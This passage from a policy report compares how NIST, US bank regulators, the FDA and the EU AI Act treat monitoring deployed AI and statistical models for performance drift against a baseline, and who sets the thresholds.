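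The workshops took place in April and May 2025, about two years after NIST published the Playbook, yet participants still complained that they had no standards to monitor against. One reason is that useful metrics differ so much between applications. One participant said that every use case calculated its metrics differently, which prevented the organisation from building a shared monitoring tool. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the findings, lists as open questions how often to monitor and whether monitoring should depend on the level of risk.

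About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies attended the workshops, so the complaints probably reflect the experience of more than a few companies. But Rao and colleagues collected opinions and published examples, which can't show how many organisations lack a baseline or how often a missing baseline has led to harm.

### US banks: from a yearly review to the bank's own schedule

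Banks had detailed guidance on monitoring models long before the NIST framework. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It covered any quantitative method that turns data into estimates, including credit scores.

The 2011 guidance asked banks to do three things:

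1. Assess whether the model's design was sound.
2. Monitor whether changes in products, clients or markets meant that the model needed adjusting or replacing.
3. Compare the model's outputs with actual outcomes.

Back-testing, one form of the third step, compares forecasts with outcomes from a period that developers did not use to build the model. The Federal Reserve wanted its frequency to match the forecast horizon, so a lender that predicts defaults within a year would test its forecasts against full years of outcomes.

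Banks were to review every model at least once a year and generally have people with no stake in the result validate it. If outcomes consistently fell outside thresholds the bank had set in advance, the Federal Reserve considered it "warranted" to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model.

On 17 April 2026, the agencies replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the comparison between outputs and outcomes, and extends it to models that banks buy from vendors, as the old guidance did. But it is looser in several ways:

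| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Which banks | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Minimum frequency | A review at least once a year | None; it depends on the model |
| Threshold | The bank's own, "predetermined" | The bank's own, "established" |
| If results stay outside it | A change to the model "is warranted" | A change "may be warranted" |

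The agencies also say they won't criticise a bank for not complying with the 2026 guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe banking practices. The end of the yearly review was less of a change for small banks. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the OCC had already clarified in 2025 that community banks did not have to validate models every year.

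Bank examiners look at whether a bank has set its own rules. The FDIC insures bank deposits and supervises many smaller banks. Its examination module *Model Risk Management* (October 2025) suggests that bank policies can specify how often to monitor, which accuracy targets to use and what to do if performance deteriorates. An examiner who follows it can ask to see the bank's threshold but has no official number to compare it with.

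### Generative AI in banks

The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call new and rapidly evolving. It covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not the language model that answers customers' questions. The OCC said the agencies planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

The OCC then issued a separate framework on 4 November 2026 for examiners reviewing what the US government now calls "super intelligence". According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it has 16 components, covering matters such as permitted uses, human oversight and the ability to suspend a system. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* describes four illustrative risk levels, based more on the consequences of a failure and the system's autonomy than on its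 technical sophistication. For example, a simple agent that can move customers' money may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC thinks validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or its behaviour changes through new prompts, model updates or a supplier's modifications. For such systems, the pre-release baseline would need regular renewal, as it does for the hospital's rented language model. However, the framework creates no new requirements, and Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do.

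### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more power over a developer's threshold, because it can examine the threshold before a product goes on sale. It does this through predetermined change control plans, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. Normally, a developer that makes a significant change to an authorised device has to apply to the FDA again. An approved plan lets the developer make the changes it describes without a new application.

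The FDA's final guidance, first issued in December 2024, recommends that a plan contain three parts:

1. A description of the planned modifications.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the criteria that a new version has to meet.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks.

Suppose the developer of the hospital's model wants to retrain it every year. The plan might require each new version to reach a sensitivity of at least 80% and a specificity of at least 94% on an untouched test set. The developer could not release a version with a sensitivity of 78% under the plan. The developer proposes these minimums, but the FDA can reject them. By law, the FDA can also require a plan to include performance requirements and a duty to notify someone if the device does not function as intended.

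These plans are designed for changes the developer makes. If the hospital's patients change while the model stays the same, there is no new version to test. The guidance recommends monitoring a device in use after an update, but a developer that never updates its model may have no plan.

In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. It wanted to know which metrics developers and hospitals track, where they get their data, how they detect a decline in performance, and what triggers a closer look. The comment period ended on 1 December 2025. The FDA stressed that it was collecting information and not proposing new requirements.

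Some binding duties apply to AI medical devices just as they do to other medical devices. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that requires manufacturers to collect feedback after production and use it to manage risk. Manufacturers must also report to the FDA, usually within 30 days, when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. However, a slow drop in sensitivity from 80% to 70% could cause many missed warnings before anyone connected a patient's injury with the model and reported it.

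### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the broadest binding requirement to compare live performance with a baseline. The requirement applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under Article 15, these systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider (usually the developer) must state the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use, so the baseline becomes part of the product's documentation.

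Article 72 requires the provider to have a plan for post-market monitoring. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements, including those in Article 15. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, but the article sets no interval between checks. Much of the data has to come from the organisations that use the system, because the provider often can't see which borrowers defaulted or which patients deteriorated.

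Other articles determine the consequences:

- A provider with reason to think that its system no longer complies must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.
- An organisation that uses a system must monitor it according to the instructions. If it has reason to believe that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.
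- A provider must report a serious incident, such as a death or a breach of fundamental-rights law, generally within 15 days of learning about it.

The Act doesn't define how far live accuracy has to fall below the declared level before a system stops complying. Article 9 requires tests against predefined metrics and thresholds that suit the system's purpose, but the provider chooses them. The provider could therefore declare a lower accuracy than it measured. If the hospital model's developer declared 90% instead of the measured 93.5%, sensitivity could drop from 80% to 45% before accuracy fell below the declared level, assuming that specificity and prevalence stayed the same. The model would then miss 550 of 1,000 deteriorating patients instead of 200. The drop in sensitivity would be visible if the developer had to declare that metric too.

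Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. In proposing the delay, the European Commission argued that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready. Those standards may define "appropriate" accuracy more concretely, but they are unlikely to set a single number because high-risk systems vary so much.

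Systems already on the market before these dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, with separate rules for those that public authorities use. Drift doesn't change a system's design, so these duties might never apply to a credit model from 2026, even if a lender keeps using it as it gets worse every year.

### How many organisations monitor their systems?

Good figures on how many organisations monitor their AI systems are scarce. TechTarget's *How leaders can spot AI drift before it hurts the business* cites a 2025 survey by Pacific.ai in which 48% of organisations said they monitored their production AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse. Pacific.ai sells AI governance services, so it benefits if companies believe monitoring is often missing. TechTarget doesn't report how many organisations answered or how Pacific.ai selected them, so the 48% can't be treated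 as an estimate for organisations in general.

The question also combines three kinds of monitoring, so a company that measured accuracy every week but didn't look for misuse might have answered no. A company could also have answered yes if it only checked a dashboard twice a year. In either case, readers can't tell from the answer whether the company had recorded a baseline. TechTarget also cites a Deloitte report in which 21% of organisations had mature governance for the risks of autonomous AI, but governance is broader than monitoring, so the two figures can't be compared.

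### Who should set the threshold?

| | Who makes the comparison | How often | Who sets the threshold | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Any organisation that adopts it | The organisation decides | The organisation | No |
| 2026 bank guidance | The bank | Depends on the model | The bank | No |
| FDA change plan | The developer | Before each planned update | The developer, with FDA approval | Yes, for changes made under the plan |
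| EU AI Act | The provider, partly with users' data | Throughout the system's life | The provider | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

None of the four sets a numerical limit. The best argument for leaving the choice to organisations is that the same fall in accuracy has different consequences in different places. Suppose a regulator required an investigation whenever accuracy fell by more than one percentage point. A hospital that scores 500 patients a month would have to investigate an unchanged model in nearly one month out of five, by chance alone. But a service that scores a million cases a day could make 9,000 more errors every day without reaching the limit. The 2026 bank guidance makes a similar point about risk, noting that a practice that works at one bank may be ineffective at another. Developers could also choose easy test cases to stay within a legal limit.

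The main argument against letting organisations choose their own thresholds is that they often pay for the repairs, while other people suffer from the errors. For instance, the hospital tolerated a four-point fall in sensitivity because it assumed that each missed warning did $2,500 of harm. If it counted only its own costs, perhaps $500 per missed warning, it would tolerate a 20-point fall. An organisation can also loosen its threshold after a bad result, unless someone else has a copy of the original.

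Participants in the workshops by Rao and colleagues said that AI developers and users have too little incentive to worry about harm to others, and asked how anyone could trust internal compliance checks. They also warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could have blind spots and become overconfident. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that the 2026 guidance leaves bankers on their own to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents.

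Regulators can set numerical limits when a task is uniform enough. For one class of continuous glucose monitors, the FDA requires evidence that more than 87% of readings are within 20% of the true blood value, with stricter limits for dangerous ranges. These devices all measure the same substance, and a laboratory can check a reading within minutes. The requirement applies before sale, not to later monitoring. Still, it suggests that fixed limits could work for narrow uses of AI with quick and reliable ground truth, though they would suit a general-purpose language model much less well.

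For most systems, it makes more sense for regulators to control how an organisation chooses its threshold than to choose the number themselves. They could require the organisation to record the threshold and the reasons for it before release, and to have it approved by someone who doesn't pay for repairs. The FDA's change plans already come close to this for updates. Extending this review to models that stay the same while their surroundings change would close the largest gap in the FDA's approach. But developers would then need a steady supply of outcome data from hospitals, and somebody would have to pay to collect it.
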